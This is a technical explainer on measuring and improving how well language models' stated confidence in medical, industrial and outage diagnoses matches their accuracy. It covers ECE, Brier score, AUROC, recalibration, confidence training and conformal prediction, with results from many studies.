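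A model that stated 63% for all 100 diagnoses would have an ECE of 0, but it would be no more useful than the program that gave every patient an 11% chance of heart failure. In *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026), for example, five language models chose among four actions at 135 decision points. A baseline that used no patient information and always gave the frequencies of the actions in earlier data had an ECE of 0.009, while the best of the five models had an ECE of 0.133. An ECE therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the ECE of such a baseline.

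### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids this problem by scoring each answer separately. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. At 90% confidence, a right diagnosis scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the 50 diagnoses in the top row of the table add up to 35 × 0.01 + 15 × 0.81 = 12.5. The 70% group adds up to 7.5 and the 50% group to 5. The total for all 100 diagnoses is 25, so the Brier score is 0.250. A model that always stated 50% would get the same score.

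A model cannot improve its expected Brier score by misstating its confidence. If a diagnosis has a true chance q of being right and the model states p, the expected cost is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

The Brier score also splits into three parts:

- Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps: 0.50 × 0.20² + 0.30 × 0.10² = 0.023.
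- Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each group differs from the overall 63%: 0.50 × 0.07² + 0.30 × 0.03² + 0.20 × 0.13² = 0.006.
- Base uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy: 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.233.

The score is 0.023 − 0.006 + 0.233 = 0.250. Resolution (0.006) is subtracted because a lower score is better and resolution reflects how well the model separates likelier diagnoses from less likely ones. The split is exact when all the answers in a group have the same stated confidence, as they do here.

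The model that always states 63% has no miscalibration and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.233. This is better than the example model's 0.250, even though the example model separates diagnoses that are right 70% of the time from diagnoses that are right 50% of the time. The example model scores worse because its stated confidences of 90% and 70% are too high. Replacing them with 70% and 60% would lower its Brier score to 0.227, below that of the constant model. A poor total can therefore hide useful information, so evaluators should also report the parts of the score.

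Base uncertainty makes it hard to compare Brier scores across test sets. A model that is right 95% of the time can score 0.048 by stating 95% confidence in every diagnosis, so a Brier score of 0.05 on an easy set of cases may not reflect any ability to spot errors.

The Brier score also penalizes extreme errors fairly mildly. A wrong diagnosis scores 0.98 at 99% confidence and 0.998 at 99.9%. The logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability given to what actually happened, is 4.6 and 6.9 for the same two errors, and it has no upper limit. The triage study shows that the choice of score can matter. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, had a Brier score of 0.610, the best of the five models and well ahead of the baseline's 0.730. On the logarithmic score it did slightly worse than the baseline, 1.371 against 1.347, probably because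 it sometimes gave almost no probability to the right action. It also ranked fourth of the five at choosing the action, so an evaluator using a different score could have ranked a different model first.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

AUROC is the usual name for the measure of discrimination in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues: how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counted as half. The example has 63 right and 37 wrong diagnoses, which make 2,331 pairs. The right diagnosis has the higher confidence in 950 pairs and the same confidence in 841, so

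AUROC = (950 + 420.5) / 2,331 = 0.59.

The model that always states 63% scores 0.5, no better than guessing. How ties are counted matters when a model uses only a few round numbers. Software that counts ties as successes would report 0.77 for the example, and software that counts them as failures would report 0.41.

AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so it doesn't measure whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) adjusted the confidence that models stated when answering open-ended questions about medical images. Average ECE among mid-sized models fell from 0.419 to 0.042, but AUROC did not change because the adjustment kept the answers in the same order.

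A high AUROC does not imply accurate answers either, because it measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared open models on medical questions, estimating confidence from the agreement among repeated answers. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best AUROC on obstetrics and gynaecology but answered only 51% of those questions correctly.

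Very accurate models raise a different difficulty because they make too few errors to rank. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) gave several models 172 examination questions in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, missed one, where it disagreed with an answer key from 2011–12 that may be out of date. The researchers calculated AUROC only for models with at least five errors.

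### Small bins and shifting edges

In the example, 35 of the 50 diagnoses at 90% confidence were right. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, shows how much of the 20-point gap could be luck. For an observed accuracy a among n answers, its limits are

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With a = 0.70 and n = 50, the interval runs from 56% to 81%. It excludes 90%, so the model really is overconfident at that level. For the 30 diagnoses at 70% confidence the interval is 42% to 75%, which includes 70%. The 10-point gap in that group could easily be chance.

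ECE counts these chance gaps as error, and they never cancel out because it ignores their direction. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 50% for every case. The expected gap between its confidence and observed accuracy is 0.19 with five cases and 0.02 with 500. Small test sets therefore make models look worse calibrated than they are, especially when the evaluator uses many bins.

The edges of the bins can matter as much as their number. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 85% confidence, all of them right, and ten at 90%, seven of them right. If the bin from 80% to 90% includes its upper edge, all 20 answers fall into it. Average confidence is then 87.5%, accuracy is 85%, and ECE is 0.025. If answers at exactly 90% go in the next bin up, the gaps between confidence and accuracy in the two bins are 15 and 20 points, and ECE is 0.175. Madrid-García and colleagues found that several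 models often give probabilities exactly on an edge, so this problem is realistic.

Adaptive calibration error (ACE) uses bins that hold equal numbers of answers instead of bins of equal width. Byun and colleagues prefer it for very overconfident models, because most of their answers fall in the top few equal-width bins. In the 100-diagnosis example, two bins of 50 give an ACE of 0.13, the same as the ECE, because no gaps run in opposite directions. But the two measures can disagree. After the adjustment to the image models' stated confidence, average ECE on open-ended questions was 0.042 but ACE was 0.100. Splitting the range where most answers fall can expose real gaps but can also add noise, so the larger figure is not necessarily more accurate. It is best to report both, along with the bin counts.

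### Rare diseases and changed surroundings

An average over all cases can hide serious miscalibration in a few. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in its diagnosis for each of 1,000 patients. It is right for 779 of the 950 with common diseases (82%) and 21 of the 50 with rare ones (42%). Overall it is right exactly 80% of the time, so its ECE is 0, even though it is overconfident by 38 points for the patients with rare diseases, whom doctors are most likely to misdiagnose.

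Real systems show similar patterns. *Aletheia* (2026), which describes a diagnostic tool for clinics with few resources, reports an overall ECE of 0.275, with the weakest calibration for the most critical conditions. The developers chose to show doctors a ranking instead of probabilities. Testoni and Calixto found that the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations also had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. By contrast, *Verbalized Uncertainty in Medical AI* reports no bias by sex or age group, but possible bias for particular diseases. Evaluators should choose the groups that matter before looking at the results, because among dozens of small groups some will look badly calibrated by chance.

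A score also depends on how common each cause is in the test set. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) describes small local models that diagnosed 260 industrial incidents from raw readings. One of them, llama3.2, blamed a faulty instrument 258 times. It therefore identified 98–99% of the instrument faults, but only 100 of the incidents were instrument faults. The same answers would score well at a plant where nearly every incident was an instrument fault.

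A subtler version of the same habit is possible with the accident files of Bi and colleagues, because most of the US aviation and vehicle-defect cases end undetermined while most cases from other agencies do not. The researchers tested a rule based only on each file's source. It reached a balanced accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 79.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on cases with a known cause and on undetermined cases.

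Calibration can fail when a model is used in a place where the causes of a symptom are more or less common. Suppose half of the children with abdominal pain at one hospital have appendicitis, and certain findings correctly raise a model's estimate to 80%. The findings multiply the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. At a clinic where 10% of such children have appendicitis, the same findings raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. A model that still stated 80% would be overconfident by 49 points, even though it gave the findings the right weight.

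A model's probabilities can be wrong in different ways at different hospitals. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) reports on a system for childhood appendicitis that ranked patients very well. In the developers' own cohort, its raw probabilities were far too high, and a prediction of 50% corresponded to an actual rate of about 5%. In a separate cohort from Düsseldorf, the probabilities were about right on average, but high ones were too high and low ones too low. A correction fitted to the first cohort would have been wrong for the second.

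### Scoring a list of possible causes

Doctors usually work from a differential diagnosis, a list of the causes that could explain the findings, and a model can assign a probability p to each. The Brier score extends to such lists by adding up (p − y)² over every cause, where y is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. The total runs from 0 to 2.

The earlier patient with a fever, a cough and a chest shadow turns out to have a tumour. One model gives pneumonia 60%, a tumour 25% and tuberculosis 15%. Another gives 60%, 5% and 35%. A score based only on the top diagnosis is the same for both, since both put 60% on pneumonia. Over the whole list, where lower is better, the first model scores 0.36 + 0.5625 + 0.0225 = 0.945 and the second scores 1.385. The first should score better because its list would have given the doctor more reason to order a scan.

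This calculation assumes that exactly one cause is true. But the patient in this case also has an infection behind the tumour, and outages often have several contributing faults. When causes can coexist, their probabilities need not sum to 100%, and an evaluator should score each cause as a separate yes-or-no question. When only one can be true, the list needs a "something else" entry so that the model can assign probability to causes that aren't listed.

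Madrid-García and colleagues tested nine model set-ups on 70 written rheumatology cases, each with a list of 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was missing from 18 of the lists, and six of the set-ups gave a wrong diagnosis at least 90% confidence in one or more of those cases. On the original lists, GPT-6 Sol was right in 76.9% of the 52 cases whose list contained the correct diagnosis, but in 57.1% of all 70 cases. When the researchers added "none of the above" to the lists, GPT-6 Sol never chose it.

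The table shows results for those 52 cases. GPT-6 Sol wrote out its probabilities, while the other four models returned them directly.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC | Right when confidence was 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.9% | 81.4% | 0.074 | 0.872 | 23 of 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 63.5% | 70.3% | 0.113 | 0.876 | 21 of 22 |
| Clef | 59.6% | 62.4% | 0.066 | 0.800 | 5 of 5 |
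| Jev | 50.0% | 65.9% | 0.174 | 0.737 | 11 of 13 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 40.4% | 73.0% | 0.331 | 0.811 | 11 of 15 |

Clef had the lowest ECE, but its confidence rarely exceeded 90%, so it would be of little use to someone who accepts only answers above that level. Microsoft-Decision-1's confidences ranked its answers reasonably well but were far too high. Jev had been almost perfectly calibrated on the examination questions, with an ECE of 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English, but this did not carry over to the cases, which were in the same specialty. With only 52 cases, small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. The 95% interval for AUROC runs from 0.60 to 0.86 for Jev and from 0.75 to 0.96 for GPT-6 Sol.

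Lists without probabilities can still be scored by their coverage, the share that contain the right answer, together with their average length. Length matters because coverage alone would reward a model for listing everything. Testoni and Calixto had three models produce sets of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B reached 85.5%, which shows overconfidence, with an average of 1.08 answers per set. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with an average of 1.18.

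A model can reach the right final diagnosis but produce a poor differential (the list of possible diagnoses), and a test that scores only the final answer would miss this weakness. A study published in April 2026 tested 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. Medical students graded the output against a standard reference manual. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all of the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time but generated poor differentials. Marc Succi, who worked on the study, told Managed Healthcare Executive in *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) that the models were much stronger at final diagnosis than at "maintaining a broad, uncertain differential".

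### How far a new finding should shift belief

A script concordance test measures how people revise a diagnosis when they learn something new. An item might describe a patient with a fever and a cough, propose pneumonia, and then add that the chest X-ray is clear. The examinee says how this changes the likelihood of pneumonia, typically on a scale from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). There is no single right answer. Each response usually earns credit in proportion to the number of experts who chose it. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, those responses earn 1, 0.5 and 0.17 points.

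*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* introduced a benchmark of 750 such items, with answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians for comparison. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the later journal version (McCoy and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. Models trained to reason step by step chose the ends of the scale too often. Models also often shifted their answer when the new information should not have changed it.

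These scores measure agreement with experts, who may react too much or too little. If panels seldom choose −2 or +2, an examinee can also gain points by never choosing them, without understanding the cases any better.

In more recent work, researchers ask models for probabilities before and after adding new information. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports the results of adding evidence to the records of patients with breathing problems. Neutral evidence did not change the predicted risk, and repeating known facts left it unchanged in 97% of cases. On this test, at least, the models did not react to irrelevant additions as the earlier ones had. But they were lopsided in a different way: when the evidence was strong, they moved further towards deterioration than towards improvement, even after allowing for how much room each prediction had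 to move.

The right size of a shift is harder to establish than its direction. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which used general statements rather than medical cases, models nearly always moved their estimates in the right direction on average, and the gap between estimates after supporting and opposing information was 35 to 57 points. But 7% to 29% of individual updates left the number unchanged, perhaps because the models favour a few round numbers. For the models the researchers ran locally, two answers to the same prompt differed by 8 to 10 points on average, so a single before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of a real shift. The dataset records only which way each statement should move a belief, so the study could not measure whether the shifts were too large or too small.

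Where a test's accuracy is known, an evaluator can calculate the right shift in confidence instead of polling experts. Suppose pneumonia has a 20% chance before a test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 15% of patients without it. A positive result multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.15 = 6, from 1:4 to 6:4, so the chance should rise to 60%. Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview's estimates with reference probabilities of this kind on five primary-care cases. It performed about as well as the older GPT-4, except on a stress test for heart disease, where it came closer to the reference range than GPT-4 or the human practitioners. Few accuracy figures exist for a line in a server log or a mark on a piece of wreckage, so evaluators in those fields usually need a panel of experts.

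## How to obtain and improve a confidence estimate

Most models do not attach a probability to a diagnosis unless asked. An evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence, read the probabilities it assigned to its words, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. These estimates are usually too high. Anyone with a record of past cases can partly correct them, and developers can train a model to state better ones.

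### Asking the model

One extra line in the prompt can ask the model for its verbal confidence, a number from 0% to 100% stated beside the diagnosis. This method works with any model that returns text and adds only a few words to the output.

A language model writes its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and the number is often much too high. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, on multiple-choice questions about medical images. On the hardest of three question sets, only 24% of its answers were right and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.656. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence was almost 90%.

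Rewording the prompt does not reliably help. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) warned several small multimodal models that they would be punished for answering wrongly with high confidence. ECE fell slightly for one model, from 0.443 to 0.425, but rose for another, from 0.277 to 0.309. A longer procedure cut ECE by about 40% on average. It added a challenge to the model's answer after the warning, then passed the model's reply to a second model, which set a new confidence. But AUROC was still only 0.55 to 0.59, so the new confidences were less inflated but still poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

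### Reading the probabilities of words

A language model writes by computing, at each step, a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. When a question has lettered options, an evaluator can read the probability of each letter directly. This requires only one answer and almost no extra computation. On the exam and quiz questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well.

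The method requires probabilities that some developers do not disclose, though anyone who runs an open model can read them. OpenAI did not disclose them for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, so *PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had to use another approach.

Confidence is harder to estimate for free-text diagnoses because one disease can have several names. Suppose a model would write "heart attack" with probability 50%, "myocardial infarction" with 40% and "angina" with 10%. The first two phrases name the same disease, so the model assigns that disease a probability of 90%, even though neither phrase alone has a probability above 50%.

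Written reasoning creates the opposite error. Once a model has written three paragraphs in favour of pneumonia, that text pushes the probability of "pneumonia" as the next word after "the diagnosis is" close to 100%, even if the model would have argued for a tumour on another run.

Later training can also distort the probabilities. Senoglu and colleagues cite earlier research in which the probabilities became less reliable after developers trained models on human preferences. Even a model designed to return probabilities can be poorly calibrated. Microsoft-Decision-1, which is designed this way, was badly overconfident on the rheumatology cases described earlier.

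### Repeating the question

To measure agreement, an evaluator sends the same prompt many times with random sampling on and counts the answers. If a model diagnoses pneumonia in 12 of 20 runs and a tumour in 8, its confidence in pneumonia is 60%. The method requires no access to the model's internals. For free-text answers, a person or another model must first group diagnoses that mean the same thing.

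The share of the most common answer ignores how the other answers are spread. An alternative uses entropy, a measure of disorder. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers and k is the number of options, the score is

1 − H / log₂ k, where H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The confidence score is 1 when all runs agree and 0 when the answers are spread evenly over all the options. With five options and 20 runs, a split of 12 and 8 scores 0.58, while a split of 12, 4 and 4 scores 0.41, although the most common answer gets 60% of the runs in both cases.

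The cost of measuring agreement between repeated answers depends mostly on how much the model writes. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran each case 20 times. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average for one answer and 29 minutes for 20, and the 20 answers used about 128,000 tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. About ten runs were enough to make the results stable. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. Measuring agreement is much cheaper when the model answers in a word or two without reasoning. For the image models that Byun and colleagues tested, 20 such answers used about as many tokens as two answers with a stated confidence.

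Agreement between runs cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model gives the same diagnosis in all 20 runs for 60 of 100 patients, and is right about 48 of those 60. All 60 diagnoses get a confidence of 100%. Another 200 runs would not separate the 12 errors from the 48 right answers, because extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how often the model gives each answer and add no information about the patient.

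Real models do repeat their errors. In the ultrasound study, Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent of the four models. Its most common answer across 20 runs was right 68 times out of 94, compared with 70 for its first answer. Han and colleagues suggest that it tended to make the same mistake on every run, so voting could not correct it. A larger model is not necessarily less prone to this. Byun and colleagues found that the smallest version of Qwen3-VL was right 56% of the time with an average agreement of 86%, and the largest version they tested was right 65% of the time with an average agreement of 95%. Agreement exceeded accuracy by about 30 points in both.

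Changing the model or the input between runs can expose some of the errors that a model repeats on every run. If a second model diagnoses a tumour and the first never did, the doctor has a reason to look again. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

### How the three methods compare

*Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models for Explainable Disease Diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an early comparison (2024) of all three methods on GPT and Llama models. Agreement generally separated right from wrong answers best, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.79, while verbal confidence was consistently too high. The results also depended on how agreement was measured. Scoring the similarity of the answers' texts discriminated best, but the scores bunched between 0.8 and 1.0 and did not match the actual accuracy. Counting the diagnoses that GPT-4 judged to be the same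 discriminated slightly less well but was better calibrated.

Han and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models, without the word probabilities. They used 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, each with images and a line or two about the patient. Besides verbal confidence and agreement, they tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence stated in those runs. If 12 of 20 runs choose pneumonia with an average confidence of 80%, pneumonia scores 0.60 × 80% = 48%.

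| Model | AUROC: stated once | AUROC: agreement | AUROC: combined | ECE: stated once | ECE: agreement | ECE: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

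No method was best for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's stated confidence was almost useless for spotting errors, but its agreement was informative. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the confidence stated in the first answer did slightly better than the alternatives. With only 94 cases, most differences within a row could be due to chance.

The combined score's low ECE is less impressive than it looks, because multiplying two numbers below 100% gives a result lower than either, which automatically reduces an overconfident model's confidence. Han and colleagues also devised the score after seeing the data, and say it needs testing on other cases. Nor does it solve the problem of repeated errors. If all 20 runs wrongly diagnose pneumonia at 90% confidence, the combined score is 90%.

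Apart from the older GPT-4o, the models in the table above were leading models in late 2025. In the October 2026 rheumatology tests by Madrid-García and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities were better calibrated and more useful for spotting errors than the stated confidence of any of those models, when the list of candidates contained the right diagnosis. The cases were written descriptions in a different specialty, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement is due to the newer model. Still, stated confidence can be informative, and an evaluator should test it on the cases at hand before paying for 20 runs of each one.

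### Checking a root cause against past incidents

Confidence is especially hard to estimate for computer outages, because a general model has little information about one company's services. Zhang and colleagues describe an incident in which machines became unreachable after an operating-system upgrade. GPT-4 gave outdated firmware as the cause, which was plausible, but the actual cause was how the operating system assigned processors to groups. GPT-4 identified the correct cause in only 43.4% of the incidents they studied, even with similar past incidents in its prompt.

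Their method, PACE-LM, treats the diagnosing model as a closed box and uses GPT-4 separately to estimate confidence:

1. A search finds past incidents that resemble the new one, about 15 on average, from a store of some 98,000 with known causes.
2. GPT-4 writes several analyses of whether these incidents provide enough evidence to judge the new one, and answers yes or no after each. The share of "yes" answers is the evidence score.
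3. GPT-4 then rates the proposed cause against the same incidents, considering whether it is true, supported and detailed enough to be useful.
4. An optimisation step converts the two scores into a confidence, using the cut-offs that give the lowest ECE on another 2,000 incidents.

Without the evidence score, the confidence estimates were seriously miscalibrated. When the past incidents provided little evidence, GPT-4 tended to overrate wrong causes and underrate right ones.

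However, GPT-4 also graded the diagnoses, by comparing them with the causes that engineers had recorded. The researchers used human labels to set the passing score, but people did not label the full test set. If GPT-4 tends to accept the same plausible errors when it estimates confidence and when it grades, the method will look better calibrated than it is.

JustDiag, the 2026 outage system described earlier, also assesses whether there is enough evidence, but it reports the remaining checks and explanations instead of a single number. PACE-LM's percentage is easier to compare with a threshold, but it would not show an engineer which check to run next.

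### Correcting confidence with past cases

Recalibration corrects a model's confidence using its accuracy on past cases. It requires only a set of cases with known causes and the model's confidence in each diagnosis. The simplest method replaces the stated confidence with the model's observed accuracy at that confidence. In the earlier example of 100 diagnoses, 90% would become 70%.

Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to the past cases, so it also covers the values in between:

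corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·c + b)),

where c is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1. For the 100 diagnoses, a = 2.12 and b = −1.06 fit closely.

| Stated confidence | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 74% |

After this correction, an engineer who acts only on diagnoses with confidence above 80% would never act on this model's advice. That is appropriate, because the model has not yet reached 80% accuracy at any confidence level.

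Evaluators should fit the curve on some cases and test it on others, because a curve always looks good on the cases it was fitted to. Byun and colleagues did this by splitting their questions into five parts. Platt scaling gave a much lower ECE than any of the prompts they tried.

But the correction keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC does not improve. Changing the order requires information that the original confidence lacks. Byun and colleagues collected ten answers for each original image and ten for a slightly altered copy. From these they calculated a score h, which estimates how likely the model was to have made up its answer instead of reading it from the image. They then replaced a·c + b in the formula with a·c + b·h + d. The coefficient for h was negative or zero in every fit, so a higher h never raised the confidence.

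On open-ended questions, this improved AUROC by 7.3 points on average. It worked less consistently on closed questions, such as yes-or-no questions, where adding the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" helped more. Most of the benefit appeared when the method was fitted on only 10 to 25 labelled examples, and the results levelled off after 100 to 200. The main drawback is that the model must generate 20 extra answers for every new question.

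Recalibration fails when the new cases differ from the old ones. Suppose the 50 diagnoses at 90% confidence were for 40 routine cases, where 32 diagnoses were right, and 10 unusual cases, where 3 were right. Overall, 35 out of 50 were right, or 70%. A referral hospital sees the reverse mix, with 10 routine cases and 40 unusual ones. At the same success rates, the model gets 8 of the routine cases and 12 of the unusual ones right, or 40% overall. The corrected confidence of 70% is 30 points too high, although the model is as good at each type of case as before.

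Changing the model or the prompt can also invalidate a correction, because "90%" from the new version may correspond to a different accuracy. In some settings a correction does carry over. Byun and colleagues fitted their extended method on one set of questions and tested it on others, with little loss. But all of their sets contained similar questions about radiology images, so this is weak evidence that a correction would work for another hospital's patients.

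### Training a model to state better confidence

Developers can also change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the well-rewarded ones. If the reward is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, the stated confidence has no effect on it. Damani and colleagues, whose method Senoglu and colleagues mention, base part of the reward on the Brier score. The reward is then

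y − (p − y)²,

where y is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, and p is the stated confidence. If the diagnosis has a chance q of being right, the average reward works out to

q² − (p − q)².

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so stating that chance gives the highest average score. The first term grows with q, so choosing the more likely diagnosis also raises the average score. A diagnosis with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%. An alternative with a 30% chance scores at most 0.09 on average.

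Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get the best possible score by giving an absurd diagnosis with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one, which some other training methods use, can bring this problem back. If correctness and the logarithmic score have equal weight, a diagnosis with a 20% chance of being right, stated with 20% confidence, receives −0.30 on average, while an absurd one stated with 0% confidence receives 0.

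A model trained this way could still learn to base its confidence on superficial features, such as how familiar a question looks. Senoglu and colleagues tried to tie confidence to the evidence by training a model on four versions of each question about a medical image. The image was either intact or replaced with a black rectangle, and the answer options were either the original set or a shuffled set with new wrong answers. Before this training, the model answered each version ten times, and the share of right answers became the target for its stated confidence.

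The training also rewards the model for changing its confidence between versions by as much as its accuracy changes. If the model is right eight times out of ten with the image and three times out of ten without it, its confidence should fall by 50 percentage points when the image is removed. Another term pulls confidence towards 50% to prevent extreme values, and a further one keeps the model's answers close to those it gave before training.

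The table shows the results for MedGemma-4B, which trained only on questions of the first type.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (same source as the training) | 0.146 | 0.184 | 0.628 | 0.926 | 81% |
| PMC-VQA (new source) | 0.445 | 0.097 | 0.533 | 0.640 | 46% |
| MedXpertQA (new source, hardest) | 0.656 | 0.184 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 23% |

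On familiar questions, the model became very good at identifying its own errors, though its ECE rose slightly, perhaps because of the pull towards 50%. On the hardest questions, its ECE improved greatly, but its AUROC remained at chance. The model had learned to state lower confidence on these questions without learning to tell which of its answers were wrong.

ConfTuner, an earlier method that the researchers adapted for comparison, also generalized poorly. It trains the model with a Brier-type penalty, but only on the normal version of each question. On Qwen2-VL-7B, its ECE was 0.068 on the familiar questions and 0.360 on the hardest. Training on all four versions gave a somewhat lower ECE on the hardest questions, 0.314. Both models tested are small and all the questions were multiple-choice, so the results may not apply to a frontier model that writes its diagnosis freely.

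Zhou and colleagues trained models, which they call ConfiDx, to recognise missing evidence instead of stating a percentage. They started from hospital notes and the official diagnostic criteria for 18 diseases. In half of the notes, they hid some of the evidence that the criteria require, and medical experts checked that the diagnosis had not changed. They then trained four open models, each with 70 billion parameters, to name the disease, cite the evidence, decide whether it was sufficient and explain what was missing.

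In one case, the note supported acute liver failure, but the criteria also require that the patient have no history of cirrhosis, and the note did not establish this. An untrained Llama model diagnosed severe metabolic acidosis and marked the information as sufficient. The trained version diagnosed acute liver failure and identified the cirrhosis history as missing.

Before training, the best model recognised 5.7% of the notes with too little evidence. After training, the four models recognised 59% to 66%. Judging by their combined scores for missed cases and false alarms, roughly a quarter of the notes they flagged were complete. Their average recognition rate fell to 47% for diseases absent from the training data and to 50% for notes from another hospital. The models were much worse at identifying what was missing, and gave only 21% to 25% of the correct explanations on the main test set.

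ConfiDx also beat five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at judging whether the evidence in published case reports was sufficient. It was right 80% to 90% of the time, while the larger models were right 45% to 65% of the time. But there were only 20 reports, and the larger models date from 2024 and early 2025. The artificial gaps are a more lasting limitation, because a model that learns to detect unmet criteria may still miss uncertainty when every criterion is met but the X-ray is blurred or two findings conflict.

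In *From Answers to Arguments*, Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write out the argument for a diagnosis. They followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into parts such as the claim, the evidence, the reasoning that connects them, the possible objections and the degree of certainty. In three training stages, the model learned to extract findings and list possible diagnoses, then to defend the leading one against its rivals, and finally to commit to a diagnosis, rate its confidence as low, medium or high, and note what was missing.

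To test the confidence labels, the researchers ran 50 cases five times each on a model with 3 billion parameters. They compared the three-stage training with a version that learned the same final format in a single stage.

| Stated confidence | One stage: answers | One stage: accuracy | Three stages: answers | Three stages: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 82 | 28.5% | 111 | 14.3% |
| Medium | 101 | 33.4% | 96 | 43.8% |
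| High | 67 | 35.2% | 43 | 82.2% |

Wrong answers with high confidence fell from 17.4% of all answers to 3.1%. Part of the drop came from using the "high" label less often. If the three-stage model had given 43 confident answers at the old accuracy of 35.2%, confident errors would still have fallen to about 11% of all answers. The rest came from applying the label to answers that were more often correct. After one-stage training, the labels had been almost unrelated to accuracy.

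The test is too small to show how large the effect would be elsewhere. The 250 answers came from 50 cases, and the 43 confident answers could have come from as few as nine. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can learn to fill in a confidence field without learning when high confidence is warranted.

### Returning a set of diagnoses

Conformal prediction uses past cases to choose how many diagnoses to list. The user picks a target, such as 80%, and the method returns a set of diagnoses that should contain the right one at least that often. It works with any model that gives each candidate a score, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

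Suppose a hospital has nine past cases with known causes. In each, the model gave some probability to the diagnosis that turned out to be right. From highest to lowest, these were

92%, 85%, 81%, 74%, 66%, 52%, 40%, 22% and 5%.

For a target of 80%, the cutoff comes from the eighth value in the list, because 0.80 × (9 cases + 1) = 8. The set then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 22%. For the earlier patient with a fever, a cough and a chest shadow, one model gave pneumonia 60%, a tumour 25% and tuberculosis 15%. If the cutoff was calculated for that same model, the set contains pneumonia and a tumour, so the doctor has a reason to order a scan.

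The rule works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the probability the model gives its true cause is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it ranks in the top eight is therefore eight in ten. In those places it is at least 22%, so the set contains the true cause.

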